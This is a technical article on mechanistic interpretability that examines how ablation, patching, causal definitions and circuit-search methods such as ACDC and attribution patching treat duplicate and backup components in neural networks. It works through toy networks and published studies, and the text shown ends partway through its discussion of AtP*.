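# How interpretability methods that find minimal sufficient components handle redundant components in neural networks

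## Background: ablation, circuits and the standards a circuit is held to

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A typical study picks one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and looks for the parts that produce it. The result is usually a small set of parts, which researchers call a circuit, and evidence that the circuit can produce the behaviour while the rest of the network is switched off. This evidence shows that the circuit is sufficient, but not whether other parts could do the same job or are already doing it. Trained networks contain many such parts.

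### The transformer as a running sum

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Two kinds of unit then process these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Each unit takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model converts the final sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one.

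Since every unit adds its output to one shared sum, a later unit can use the output of any earlier unit. So researchers draw the model as a graph, with units as nodes and an edge wherever one unit's output feeds another. A component is any part of this graph that a researcher can alter separately: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, a learned feature (a direction in the model's activations found by a separate training procedure), or a single edge.

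The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference: the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. (A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".)

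The logit difference suits a network that sums its components' outputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, so a researcher can attribute a share of it to each component. They add that effects which only make names in general more likely cancel out. They also warn of a false positive when a model has been given an altered input and favours the wrong name, because an intervention that just damages the model lowers the wrong name's score and so looks like an improvement.

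### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate (remove) it by replacing its output with an uninformative value, then run the model again. The choice of value affects the result.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a roughly constant input. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". If a head normally outputs "Mary", mean ablation keeps the information that a name comes next but removes the information about which name.

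The average of a component's activations can be a value that never occurs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre, where there are no activations. Resample ablation avoids this by substituting the component's actual value on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced a widely used search algorithm, cites the argument that zeros and means both push the model too far from states it could be in. However, resampling needs suitable paired inputs. Different ablations can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

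With paired inputs, such as the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", the substitution can run in either direction. Noising runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and inserts one component's activation from the Louvre prompt. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the component was necessary for keeping the answer. Denoising runs the model on the Louvre prompt and inserts one component's activation from the Colosseum prompt. If "Rome" comes back, the component was sufficient to restore it.

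Noising and denoising can pick out different components even when there is no error in the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising picks out the head, the neuron and both input words, because corrupting any one of them prevents the correct answer. Denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head has no effect while "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron is enough because its activation already reflects everything before it.

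A component's total effect on the output includes its direct effect and any effect it has through later components. A head that writes "Mary" into the final sum affects the answer directly, while a head that marks "John" as repeated acts indirectly, by changing which name a later head copies. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, since everything downstream of the removed component recomputes. To measure the direct effect, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which gives one head its value from an altered sentence, freezes all other heads at their original values, and measures how much the output changes. They let the MLP layers recompute, so their "direct" effect includes whatever passes through MLPs, which stricter versions exclude. When later components compensate for its removal, a head with a large direct effect may show almost no total effect.

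### Duplicates and backups

Evidence that networks contain spare capacity is older than the study of circuits. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads in two trained models, an English-to-French translation transformer and BERT, an early language model which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 significantly changed translation quality when removed individually, and removing 4 of those improved it. Most layers in both models still worked with just one head, but reducing the translation model's last encoder-decoder layer to one head lowered BLEU, the standard translation score, by at least 13.5 points from about 36.

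When they removed heads cumulatively across the whole network, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. After that, performance dropped sharply. If every head that seemed dispensable on its own had been idle, removing all of them together should have been harmless too. At least some were therefore individually dispensable but jointly needed, as redundancy predicts, although many small, additive contributions would look much the same. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's MLP layers. Knocking out any one layer except the first left the model good at the IOI task, but knocking out all the layers after the first made it unable to do the task. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat the coexistence of specialised heads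 with this much redundancy as a central finding of the head-removal studies they review.

A redundant component can be an active duplicate or a dormant backup. An active duplicate does the same job as another component at the same time, so both write the answer into the residual stream during a normal run. A dormant backup contributes little until another component is gone. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads take over when the heads that normally copy the name are knocked out. In both cases, the behaviour survives when the main component is removed. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the second component was doing before the removal.

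### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for a circuit, and later work mostly uses these or variants of them. Let M be the whole model and C a circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference on the task when the researcher ablates everything outside C, and F(M) is the same average for the intact model, which is 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well on its own as the full model does, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures task performance, M is the model and C is the circuit. The circuit of 26 attention heads in "Interpretability in the Wild" had a gap of 0.46 and recovered 87% of the model's performance. Many later papers report faithfulness as a ratio instead, with 1 as the ideal.

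A toy model they describe shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either does (an OR gate). C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ misses half of what the model is doing.

The completeness standard is meant to catch this. It requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of C, where C∖K is the circuit with K removed and M∖K is the model with K removed. The circuit and the model should therefore behave similarly whichever of the circuit's components are removed from both. In the toy model, suppose the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁. Removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, but the model still works because it has C₂. The large difference shows that the proposed circuit omitted C₂.

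A dormant backup outside the circuit produces the same large difference. Yet Wang and colleagues describe a complete circuit as one that contains all the nodes used to perform the task, and a dormant backup is barely used in a normal run. Their formula is therefore stricter than their description, because it also covers how the model behaves when components are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that backup behaviour fits poorly with attempts to define a circuit.

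Completeness is hard to test in practice because it must hold for every subset K of the circuit, and the number of subsets doubles with each component added, so nobody can check them all. Wang and colleagues removed random subsets, then whole classes of heads with the same function, and their circuit looked complete on both tests. But when they built K step by step, choosing each removal to make the discrepancy between the circuit and the model as large as possible, they found sets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer. Random and class-wise removals easily showed that this circuit was incomplete, but its faithfulness score didn't, since its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, at least as good as the fuller circuit's.

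Later studies have varied in how hard they search for a bad K. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which also studied IOI, removed only whole classes of heads, the kind of test that the original circuit had passed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) tested a circuit in the language model Llama-7B by removing both random sets and functional groups of heads, and still concluded that the circuit probably lacked some heads.

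The minimality criterion is meant to exclude components that contribute nothing to the circuit. It requires that for every component v in C, there is some set K, drawn from the rest of C, such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. So v need not matter in the intact circuit, provided it matters after some other removal. The combined circuit C₁∪C₂ passes because every part of C₁ becomes indispensable once C₂ is removed, and vice versa. C₁ alone also passes, so minimality in this sense allows duplicates and does not require the smallest circuit that works. The criterion can also be easy to meet in practice, since some heads in the IOI circuit qualified with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

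### Two later substitutes

Because sampling K is unreliable, many researchers now use "completeness" for a different test that takes much less compute, in which they remove the whole circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour fails. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) adopt it for this reason in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures the share of the model's performance that survives the removal, so a perfect circuit scores 0. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls its version "kill" and scales it the other way, with 1 meaning that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate component. A circuit can do well both on this test and when run alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for choosing between "is" and "are" in five small language models. The circuits kept roughly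 90 to 94% of the models' accuracy when run alone, and removing their edges left accuracy below 1%.

The removal test catches the toy case, because taking out C₁ leaves C₂ working. But it checks only one of the subsets covered by the original definition, K = C, so it misses some omissions. Suppose two duplicate heads both feed a single later neuron, and the proposed circuit contains one head and the neuron. Removing the circuit removes the neuron, so the behaviour fails and the circuit counts as complete even though it omits the second head. Setting K to the first head alone would have revealed the omission. The test also does not check sufficiency. If a behaviour needs two inputs at once (an AND gate), removing either one destroys it, so a circuit with only one of them can pass.

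Most current work also replaces minimality with sparsity, a preference for fewer components, which Chen and colleagues measure as the circuit's share of all the edges in the model. Researchers search for the circuit that best matches the model's output within a size limit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only to have found a sufficient circuit, not the smallest one. They too consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. This preference seems sensible for most purposes. In the toy model, adding C₂ to C₁ doubles the circuit's size without improving faithfulness, so a search that rewards small circuits will leave C₂ out.

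## Why one-at-a-time tests and minimal sets leave redundant components out

Two invented networks, small enough to work out by hand, show how an explanation leaves out active duplicates and dormant backups. Both take an input X that is either 0 or 1, pass it to two components, A and B, and output Y = min(1, A + B). This last step is an OR gate, so Y is 1 when A, B or both output 1.

In the duplicate network, components A and B both copy the input X, so when X = 1 both are on, and either alone would have been enough.

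In the backup network, A = X and B = X(1 − A). When X = 1, A outputs 1, so B outputs 0. B outputs 1 only if an intervention sets A to 0 while X is still 1.

The behaviour to explain is that Y = 1 when X = 1. Removing a component here means setting its output to 0 and recomputing everything after it. Since A and B both output 0 when X = 0, this gives the same result as noising with activations from the X = 0 run.

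### Testing A and B one at a time

In the duplicate network at X = 1, removing A alone leaves Y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and removing B alone gives the same result. Removing both takes Y to 0. A researcher who ablated components one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though nothing else in the network produces the output.

Denoising gives the opposite result. In the X = 0 run, everything is 0. Inserting A's normal value of 1 raises Y to 1, and so does inserting B's normal value instead.

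Gradient methods estimate a component's importance from the slope of the output, which is how much Y changes relative to a tiny change in that component's activation. At A = B = 1, the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so the slope is 0 for both components. Integrated gradients does better because it averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual activations. As A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for each is 1 until they reach 1/2 and 0 after that, so each component scores 1/2.

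The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, also gives A and B 1/2 each. To calculate it, a researcher starts with every component removed, adds them back one by one, and averages the change each one makes to Y over all possible orders. A raises Y from 0 to 1 if it is added before B, and doesn't change Y if it is added after.

In the backup network, removing A alone doesn't change the output, because B turns on and replaces it. Removing B alone doesn't change the output either, because B was already at 0. Inserting B's normal value into the X = 0 run has no effect, because it replaces a 0 with a 0. B's effect on the output shows up only when B is removed after A.

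The table gives the change in Y, or the score, for each component. In the two gradient rows, the activations of A and B count as separate inputs to the final step.

| Measurement at X = 1 | Duplicate network: A | Duplicate network: B | Backup network: A | Backup network: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it after the other has gone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
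| Remove it while holding the other at its normal value (direct effect) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Insert its normal value into the X = 0 run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | undefined (A + B is exactly at the cap) | undefined (A + B is exactly at the cap) |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value detects both kinds of redundancy but doesn't distinguish between them, because it depends only on four outcomes that are the same in both networks. Y is 1 when both components or either one alone is in place, and 0 when neither is. Any other score that uses only those four outcomes has the same limitation. Removal therefore shows whether B can replace A, but not whether B was already working in the normal run. The rows that depend on B's normal activation do distinguish the two networks, but they give the backup a score of 0, the same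 as a component that does nothing.

The Shapley result also depends on letting B recompute. If the researcher holds B at its normal value of 0 throughout, A gets all the credit.

Noising and denoising each miss some components. Chen and colleagues prove this for circuits that combine OR gates with AND gates, which need all of their inputs, and ADDER gates, which sum them. Noising recovers every input to an AND or ADDER gate but not to an OR gate, because the remaining inputs keep the output up. Denoising recovers every input to an OR or ADDER gate but not to an AND gate, because restoring one input has no effect while another is still missing. Using both methods recovers the inputs to all three gates, but it doesn't work for the backup network, because B has no normal activity to insert.

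A study's definitions can include a choice of direction. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which examines how language models match verbs to their subjects, counts a component as necessary if mean ablation brings the model's preference for the correct verb close to zero. It counts a component as sufficient if exchanging its activations between a singular and a plural sentence shifts the predicted verb. By analogy, neither A nor B in the duplicate network would count as necessary. Each would count as sufficient when the 1 goes into the X = 0 run, but not when the 0 goes into the X = 1 run.

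### What a preference for the fewest components does

In the duplicate network, {A} alone gives Y = 1, and so does {B}. Both are smallest sufficient sets. Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality tests give the same results here as for the two identical circuits in their toy model. {A} fails completeness with K = {A}, and {A, B} passes minimality. The preference for the fewest components, rather than minimality as they define it, therefore leaves out one of the duplicates.

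According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input to each OR gate, and any one will do. They call a set complete if removing it breaks the behaviour. The smallest complete set contains every input to each OR and ADDER gate, but only one input to each AND gate, and again any one will do. Choosing the smallest set under either criterion therefore leaves out edges that the other would keep.

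In the backup network, {A} and {B} are both smallest sufficient sets. Testing {B} alone means ablating A, which switches B on, and B then reproduces the behaviour perfectly. A search for the smallest faithful circuit could therefore return {B}, even though B outputs 0 whenever the network runs normally. This is arguably worse than omitting a redundant component, because the explanation then consists of a component that played no part in the original behaviour.

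### The logic of sufficient sets

Real circuits combine AND and OR gates. Suppose a behaviour requires component C and at least one of A and B, and the network also contains a component D that plays no role in the behaviour. The minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any member is removed, are {A, C} and {B, C}.

C is in both {A, C} and {B, C}, so the behaviour can't occur without it. A and B are each in only one set, so each is replaceable. D is in neither and is unused. A method that returns only {A, C} doesn't show that A is replaceable and C isn't, and it doesn't distinguish B from D, since it omits both.

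The minimal disabling sets give the same information. These are the groups of components whose removal stops the behaviour, with no unnecessary members. In this example they are {C} and {A, B}. Each shares at least one member with every minimal sufficient set, because removing it has to break all of them. One-at-a-time ablation finds only the disabling sets that have a single member, so here it finds {C} and misses {A, B}. If a network had ten interchangeable copies of A, a researcher would have to remove all ten together to change the output.

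Philosophers worked out much of this logic for everyday causes. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

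A fits this description in the example above. A isn't sufficient without C, {A, C} isn't sufficient without A, and {A, C} isn't the only sufficient set. The same is true of B. C also qualifies, because Mackie's definition allows an INUS condition to be necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient condition. In the duplicate network, where A is sufficient by itself, Mackie's term for A is "at least an INUS condition".

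According to Mackie, people who say that one thing caused another on a particular occasion often imply, among other things, that no other sufficient condition was present. In the backup network, A meets this requirement because B is at 0. In the duplicate network, B is also on, so by this requirement neither A nor B can be said to have caused the output.

Sorting components into necessary, replaceable and unused works only if adding a component never disrupts the behaviour, which isn't true of real networks. The IOI circuit, for example, contains heads that lower the right answer's logit. Suppose a component N also copies X, but its output is subtracted, so that Y = 1 only when A + B − N is at least 1. With A, B and N all on, the sum is exactly 1 and the behaviour occurs.

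Now {A} is sufficient and {B} is sufficient, but {A, N} isn't, because N cancels A. Removing A from the full network stops the behaviour, so A is necessary there, even though the sufficient set {B} doesn't contain it. N is in no minimal sufficient set and so counts as unused, yet it is why the full network needs both A and B. Removing more components can also do less damage, since removing A alone stops the behaviour but removing both A and N doesn't.

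Mackie's scheme can handle this because it allows an absence, such as the missing sprinkler, to be a condition. A circuit lists only the components to keep. Running it alone ablates everything else, so the absence of any suppressor outside the circuit is an unstated condition. This may partly explain why the simpler IOI circuit, which left out the backups and some of the opposing heads, scored so well on faithfulness.

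### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these philosophical problems to ablation experiments. Most causal methods in interpretability rely on the counterfactual theory of causation, on which an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a standard problem case for the theory, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same time. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so according to the theory, the breaking depends on neither throw.

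This is overdetermination, in which several causes operate at once and each is sufficient by itself, as in the duplicate network. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and prevents another from doing so, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, and the backup network is also a case of it, since A's activity keeps B off.

In the backup network, B replaces A completely, so ablating A doesn't change the output, and simple ablation misses both components. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup, but this is right only when the backup makes up for just part of the loss.

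His central claim is that ablation methods systematically lower recall, the share of the relevant components that a method finds. Redundancy seems to be common in trained networks. As evidence, he points out that engineers can prune these networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance. He concludes that recall is probably much lower than researchers expect, and that it is unclear how many components the methods miss or what kind they are.

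The same problem can arise with components that aren't exact copies. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two might have almost the same effect, so removing either one alone would change little. A more varied set would include questions on which their effects differ, so he recommends using diverse inputs when searching for components.

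Mueller thinks preempted components are easier to find than overdetermined ones, because a researcher can remove what an earlier search found and see whether anything new starts to matter. Overdetermination offers no obvious starting point, so it may require a search over sets of components. Testing every set is impractical, since even the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. It builds up a set one component at a time, although in the duplicate network its first choice would be a guess.

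He also recommends intervening in both directions, by ablating a component when it is active and forcing its activation up when it isn't. Forcing B to 1 at X = 0 gives Y = 1 in both toy networks, so this would find the backup that ordinary denoising misses. But in the backup network, B doesn't output 1 on either input unless A is removed, so the test is evidence only that B can produce Y = 1, which is weaker than evidence that it does so in the intact network.

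Mueller responds to the objection that missing some components is acceptable when there are so many to search through. He answers that the misses may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will more often miss the components that encode those kinds, and the resulting account of the network will be biased as well as incomplete. Mueller raises this variation in redundancy as a possibility but doesn't demonstrate it.

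The other objection is that the examples treat causation as all or nothing, whereas effects in a neural network come in degrees, so a redundant component might still have a measurable effect. Mueller accepts that partial causes are easier to handle on a continuous scale, but notes that researchers usually set a threshold and discard components whose effects fall below it, which makes the result all or nothing again.

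For example, suppose a network's output is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) of a sum that starts at −3, and components A and B each add 6 to the sum. The output is about 0.05 with neither component, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. Removing either one lowers the output by about 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. A one-at-a-time test that keeps only components whose removal lowers the output by at least 0.1 would therefore exclude both.

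He concedes, however, that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions will often add up, so each has a measurable share that ablation can find. He also acknowledges that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were already examples of preemption. So the argument establishes that ablation can miss duplicates, but how often it does depends on how often real components saturate their targets, and we can't learn that from toy networks.

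Researchers have since looked for evidence of redundancy by removing components in groups and by searching for a second circuit after deleting the first. Not every behaviour seems to have a second circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting a circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four language models left no compact replacement that the same search method could find.

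### Which component caused the output

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first proposed a now well-developed repair to the counterfactual theory in 2001. They describe a situation with variables and equations, as in the toy networks, and define when one variable's value is an actual cause of a particular outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares the original version with a stricter one. Both start from the legal "but-for" test (would the outcome have been different but for this event?) and differ in how the other variables may be set during the test.

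The original definition allows setting other variables to values they didn't have. Under those changes, the outcome must still occur when the candidate cause keeps its actual value, even if some of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. In the duplicate network, Y stays at 1 when B is set to 0, then drops to 0 when A is switched off. A is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B.

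The modified definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. In the duplicate network, B stays at 1, so switching A off doesn't change the output, and A by itself isn't a cause. Switching off both A and B changes the output, and neither is enough alone, so the pair is the cause and each component is part of it.

Under both definitions, A is the only cause in the backup network. If B is held at its actual value of 0, switching A off makes Y fall to 0. B isn't a cause, because raising it from 0 to 1 can never lower Y. Halpern treats the rock-throwing example the same way. He adds a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle and holds it at "no" while asking what would have happened without Suzy's throw.

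Researchers also hold the other components at their normal values when they measure a direct effect, which is why the table's direct-effect row lists A for the backup network. This measurement misses both duplicates, which the modified definition finds only by changing them together. No version of the definition counts a dormant backup as a cause, which is sensible if the aim is to explain how the network produced a particular output. But Wang and colleagues' completeness formula requires the backup, so a circuit can include every actual cause and still fail the completeness test.

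The Shapley value gives B half the credit in the backup network, which differs from the Halpern-Pearl verdict. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, a woman who also has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not have got her the loan, because she would then have failed the credit check. Changing only her credit would not have helped either, because the bank would still have rejected her as a woman. Attribution methods such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, tend to divide the blame about evenly between her gender and her credit. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, only her gender is a cause, because the definition holds fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check.

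Urbaniak and colleagues regard the even split as a mistake, and it is one if the goal is to explain why the bank rejected Alice. But the split is useful to a researcher looking for backup components, because it gives B a score above zero.

Chockler and Halpern define a variable's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that variable. Each component in the duplicate network scores 1/2, while in the backup network A scores 1 and B scores 0. With ten identical copies, each would score 1/10, and the Shapley value would be the same. So even when duplicates get nonzero scores, those scores shrink as the number of duplicates grows, and a threshold can still exclude all of them.

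Duplicates of unequal strength are also a problem. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given no poison, the modified definition makes her the only cause, because removing her dose is enough to save Bob. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane and Julie are joint causes. Dyrkolbotn finds it odd that Jane's status depends on Julie's options.

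Ablation has the same peculiarity, since whether A appears to be part of the mechanism depends on the value the researcher chooses to replace B's output. Suppose A outputs 1/2, B outputs 1, and Y needs a total of at least 1. If the researcher replaces B's output with zero, the behaviour stops whether or not A is present, so A appears irrelevant. If the researcher instead uses a mean value of 1/2, the behaviour continues until A is removed as well, so A appears to be part of the mechanism.

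Dyrkolbotn proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was preempted. For a network, this would mean calling component B a backup only after checking that it was inactive in the normal run. An unchanged output after removing B would not be enough.

### Why minimality does not give a unique answer

If {A} and {B} explain the duplicate network equally well, some further preference might seem able to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that no even-handed preference can. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

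The proof uses the duplicate network, with X equal to 1 with probability p. The candidate circuits are the empty set, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Each candidate's error is how often its output differs from the network's when everything outside the candidate is set to 0. The empty set is wrong with probability p and the other three are never wrong, so those three tie for the lowest error.

Asking for the fewest components rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the components alike must give both circuits the same score. A search algorithm will still return one of them, but the choice depends on something incidental, such as the order in which it visits the components. If faithfulness is the only evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting that either pathway suffices instead of picking one.

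Adding interventions on single components, and comparing the network's response with each candidate's prediction, does produce a unique answer. Suppose X = 0. If a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it doesn't contain A. Likewise, the circuit {A} wrongly predicts 0 if the researcher sets B to 1. Only {A, B} predicts correctly every time, and the preference for small circuits had eliminated it.

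Single interventions succeed here, where one-at-a-time ablation fails, because the researcher compares the output with what it would be if the candidate circuit were complete. Ordinary ablation looks only for a change in the network's output, and removing A produces none. But if A were the whole mechanism, removing it at X = 1 would change Y to 0. Y stays at 1, so A is not the whole mechanism. This is again Wang and colleagues' completeness test with K = {A}.

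With three copies, removing one component at a time is no longer enough to reveal that a candidate omits a copy. Let D = X be the third copy and {A, B} the candidate. At X = 1, the network and the candidate both still output 1 after any single removal, so the candidate predicts every result correctly. Setting D to 1 at X = 0 reveals the omission, because the network outputs 1 and the candidate outputs 0. But if D were a second backup, active only when both A and B were removed, its normal value would be 0 on either input. Setting D only to values it takes in normal runs would then never reveal the omission.

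Adding interventions can't make the ambiguity worse as long as some candidate explanation predicts all their results correctly, because any explanation that passes the longer list of tests also passes the shorter one. But it is hard to know which interventions to add. In the toy case, they are clear from the network's structure. In large networks, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves finding the interventions that separate them as an open problem.

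## What pruning, attribution and learned masks keep and drop

Even a small model has too many possible circuits to compare them all, so researchers rely on search algorithms, and the choice of algorithm affects which redundant components end up in the circuit. Chen and colleagues sort the common algorithms into greedy searches, which prune the network one piece at a time; linear estimates, which score every piece using gradients; and learned masks, which optimise the whole selection at once. In the duplicate network, where A and B both copy X and Y = min(1, A + B), a greedy search or a learned mask keeps one of the two components, while a plain gradient estimate keeps neither.

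### Greedy pruning

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each component, ACDC tests the incoming edges one at a time. It removes an edge by replacing its value with the value from a corrupted input, then measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. If removing the edge raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves it out permanently and tests the next edge without it.

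If ACDC tests A's edge to Y first in the duplicate network, B still holds the output at 1, so the KL divergence doesn't change and ACDC removes A's edge. When it reaches B's edge, only B supports the output, so it keeps that edge. Testing in the opposite order keeps A's edge instead. With ten copies, ACDC would remove the edges of the first nine it tests and keep the last one.

The same thing happened in a one-layer transformer that ACDC's designers built to contain an OR gate, where ACDC kept one of the two attention heads. The heads, x and y, each output 1, and an MLP computed 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0.

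By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. So when equal duplicates feed the same component, it keeps the earliest, lowest-numbered one, which is an arbitrary choice. In a trained two-layer transformer that continues repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", testing the heads in increasing order produced better circuits.

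On the IOI task, one ACDC run kept nine attention heads, all from the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Those nine were enough to do the task. ACDC kept the heads that lower the right answer's logit only at a much lower threshold, where it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't documented. When it maximised the logit difference instead of minimising the KL divergence, it didn't keep the heads that lower the logit at any threshold.

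In the backup network, where B = X(1 − A) turns on only when A is off, the result depends on whether the search removes edges or whole components. ACDC removes edges. Cutting the edge from A to Y leaves the edge from A to B intact, so A still suppresses B. Y therefore falls to 0, and ACDC keeps the edge from A to Y. The edge from B to Y carries 0 whether or not the edge from A to Y is cut, so ACDC drops it regardless of the order in which it tests the edges.

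A greedy search over whole components can do the reverse. If it removes A first, B turns on and the search returns B alone.

### Gradient estimates

ACDC runs the model again for every edge, which becomes too slow for large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Measuring each one's effect directly would take a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward runs and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. Its estimate for a component n is

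(n(noise) − n(clean)) · ∂L/∂n

where n(clean) and n(noise) are the component's activations on the normal and corrupted inputs, L is the measure of behaviour, and ∂L/∂n is the slope of L with respect to n on the normal input. So the estimate is the change in activation times the slope. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges.

In the duplicate network at X = 1, both activations would change by −1 but both slopes are 0, so A and B each score 0. Chen and colleagues found that EAP misses both inputs to a toy OR gate in this way. In the backup network, B scores 0 whatever the slope is, because its activation is 0 on both inputs.

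Attribution patching approximates the effect of noising one component at a time. In the duplicate network that effect is 0, so the zeros it produces are accurate. Kramár and colleagues designed an improved version, AtP\*, to miss fewer components. Its two corrections are meant to bring the estimate closer to the true single-component effect, so we can expect only limited help from them here.

The first correction deals with saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from other positions, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to 1. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a tiny change to a query or key barely alters the weights, so the gradient is close to 0. Swapping in the whole query from the corrupted input might still shift attention to other tokens. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights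 exactly after each swap and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward runs in total.

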